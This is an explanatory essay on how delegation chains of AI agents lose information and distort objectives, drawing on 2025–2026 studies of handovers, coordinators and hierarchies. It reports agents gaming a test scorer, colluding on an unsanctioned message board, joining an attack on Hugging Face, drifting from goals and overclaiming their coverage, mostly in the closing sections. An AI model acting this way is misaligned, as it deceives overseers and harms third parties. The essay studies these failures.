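Replacing the agent did little or no harm, and with GPT-6 Astra the fresh agents scored slightly higher. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. The totals are probably exaggerated because they come from the ten worst games, but the pattern also holds across all 56 games. Over that full set, letting the writer read the full record regained 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

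Better instructions helped much less than letting the writer read the record. In its ten worst games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one, and 3.47 when the writer could read the record. Notes of 1,500 characters also raised the score, to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

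A stronger model may only move the problem to harder work. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games that a single agent solved within two lives, but it lost 1.01 marks in games that the single agent needed more than four lives to solve or never solved. Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work such as software engineering, but the games show that a chain can lose a lot even when every agent is trying to win the same game.

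### Requirements that weaken along the way

When information is lost between agents, the result can look like a distorted objective. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which one agent correctly finds that a condition must be met before the work can continue. As agents summarise this finding for one another, the requirement can become a caveat that the last agent mentions and then ignores. After several rounds of compression, the requirement no longer blocked the action in 97.2% of cases.

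Sun and colleagues then restored the full description of the requirement and left the rest of the handover unchanged. The last agent recognised the requirement in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and the share of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. This is essentially the test that distinguishes a missing explanation from a bad objective in the login-page example. The agent behaved well once it had the information, so its objective did not need to change.

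A similar repair works in pipelines, where each model completes one stage of a problem and passes on its result. The repair is to give later stages the original problem. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found losses of up to 40.5 percentage points in accuracy, which it attributes to later stages no longer having that problem. On a set of arithmetic problems, adding filler text instead of the original problem recovered none of the lost accuracy. The loss varied between 4.5 and 36.5 points when the instruction for a single stage was changed, so the number of stages alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a pipeline will lose.

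Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that agents should transfer authority, responsibility and a clear statement of intent along with a task. The results on weakened requirements support including the statement of intent, but the paper proposes a framework and does not test it.

### What a coordinator adds

If every layer caused a loss, adding a coordinator above a group of agents should make their results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures in 260 combinations of model, structure and task, giving each structure a similar computing budget. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. In one structure, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a coordinating agent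 divided the task and checked the results.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The figures are average success rates, a few of them calculated from percentage changes reported by Kim and colleagues. Adding a coordinator to separate agents improved the results in five of the six tasks, which is evidence against a simple rule that more layers mean more loss. The coordinator checked the work as well as passing it on, and agents overlooked earlier information less often.

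A coordinated team clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where agents could study different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the teams used much of their budget on messages. For software repair and command-line work, Kim and colleagues tested only 20 problems per combination, so small differences there mean little.

They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

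A single coordinator can still be an information bottleneck. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that delegating searches to other agents did not consistently improve accuracy. For questions about events after the coordinator's training data ended, delegation could make the answers much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tools itself.

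### Does a deeper hierarchy do worse?

Few studies use more than one coordinator, and their results conflict. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes one study in which flat teams beat hierarchical ones on commonsense and social reasoning, and another in which a layered system did better on reading comprehension and multi-step questions.

In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), shallower hierarchies did better. The hierarchies that people designed performed best and averaged 1.20 levels deep, while those that LLMs designed without a critic performed worst and averaged 1.56. The human designs were also better balanced and had fewer managers than the worst group, so depth may not explain the difference.

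Deeper delegation can also be useful. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents to create sub-agents, which could create their own. On one benchmark, the chains reached an average depth of 2.9 on problems that a single agent could also solve, and 4 on problems that only the recursive system solved. The system chose its own depth, so harder problems may have led to longer chains. It was 18 times slower than the single agent on problems that both could solve.

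Agents make more mistakes as their working record grows, which is one reason to hand work over. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measured this decline and the loss from a handover separately in a financial ledger reconciliation task. They predicted that dividing the work would give better results beyond about 10 steps, and it did at 20, 50 and 100. These are steps in a task, not layers of management, but the results show that the gain from a handover can exceed the loss.

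*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tries to estimate Williamson's fraction for AI agents from records of failures in multi-agent systems. It finds that between 93% and 98% of tasks survive each handover. If that rate were constant, between 66% and 87% would survive six handovers. The true loss is probably smaller, because a run that goes wrong tends to repeat itself and so records more handovers. The estimate also assumes a constant rate, but the rate was not constant for the messages in Zeng's chains.

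### Work that the principal cannot see

Catalogues of failures in multi-agent systems are of limited use for identifying incentive distortion because of how they classify errors. The best-known catalogue, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorts 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), these concern system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. "Misalignment" here covers any delegation that departs from what was intended, including through a misunderstanding, so the category doesn't isolate incentive distortion.

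*AgentAsk* (2025) classifies 824 errors that occurred at handovers between agents. Missing, ambiguous or corrupted information accounts for 93% of them, and the other 7% involve an agent unsuited to its role. The classification has no category for an agent that understood the whole task but worked only on the part it expected someone to check. Information problems are therefore common at handovers, but we can't conclude from these figures that incentive distortion is rare.

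An experiment on reviewing files comes closer to measuring neglect. Someone who reads only the final review cannot easily tell how many files the agent opened, so careful reading resembles the unmeasured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents required to use sub-agents with agents forbidden to use them, in 1,200 runs with six models and five scenarios. Using sub-agents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the average depth of reading from 67.0% to 87.3%.

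In this case an extra layer reduced neglect, perhaps simply because more agents could read more text. But when the sub-agents' reading was incomplete, the final review could still mislead the user about how much they had covered. The experiment did not vary the reward for the visible part of the work, so it cannot show whether a stronger reward would have drawn effort away from reading.

Agents can also put their own role above the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes checking agents that reject good answers because they give too much weight to accepting only those beyond doubt. This resembles a manager who optimises a local measure at the principal's expense. However, it occurs at a single handover, and it is unclear from the description whether such errors accumulate through further layers.

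Some evidence suggests that an agent can drift from its goal when it takes over from an agent that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profit over 30 steps while under pressure to pursue something else. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept to the goal when they started from the beginning, but drifted from it when they took over a run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini stayed close to the goal even when they took over such a run.

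Inherited drift is one way that errors at successive handovers can go in the same direction, although the later agent in this experiment seems to copy a pattern of behaviour rather than respond to a reward. The experiment has only one handover, so we can't tell whether a third or fourth agent would drift further.

### Coordination without a bribe

The clearest case of AI agents working together against the people testing them occurred in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work separately. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 eventually joined the attack, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents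 found a way to coordinate*.

The agents were trying to get passing scores on cybersecurity tests, some of which they believed were impossible. They pooled what they learned about the automated scoring system and looked for ways to make it accept false solutions. In the terms of the economic models, they were gaming a performance measure together.

This differed from the collusion that Tirole modelled, in which an agent buys a supervisor's silence. The agents were peers, the scorer was a program, and no side payment seems to have been necessary. An agent that found something useful would lose little by sharing it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents even accepted failure on their own task to help the group. A self-interested worker would normally want compensation for that. Agents with similar training may have treated the group's success as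 their own goal, but the incident alone does not establish why they cooperated.

The agents also did not remain entirely equal. Shivam reports that one of them issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and that the agents receiving them often delegated further. The investigators sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. A hierarchy had formed without anyone designing it, but no one has measured how much was lost between its levels.

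Another case suggests that such cooperation is not limited to one evaluation. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used a public website to share answers and techniques during a research task, although their developers had not meant them to write anything online. The analysts could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so their account of the agents' motives is tentative.

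*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests a setup closer to Tirole's model. One agent, the supervisor, has to check another's work and may approve it only after seeing a complete log. The log does not arrive, but the experimenters, acting as the principal, reward the supervisor for approving anyway. They then stop the reward or replace the other agent to see whether the supervisor goes back to following the rules. Here the principal's own reward corrupts the supervisor, so no agent has to bribe it. Raising the reward for honest reports, as Tirole recommends, would help only if the supervisor still responds to rewards after learning to approve work without the log.

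The July incident also shows how hard it can be to find an independent supervisor. METR's investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have detected it if it had.
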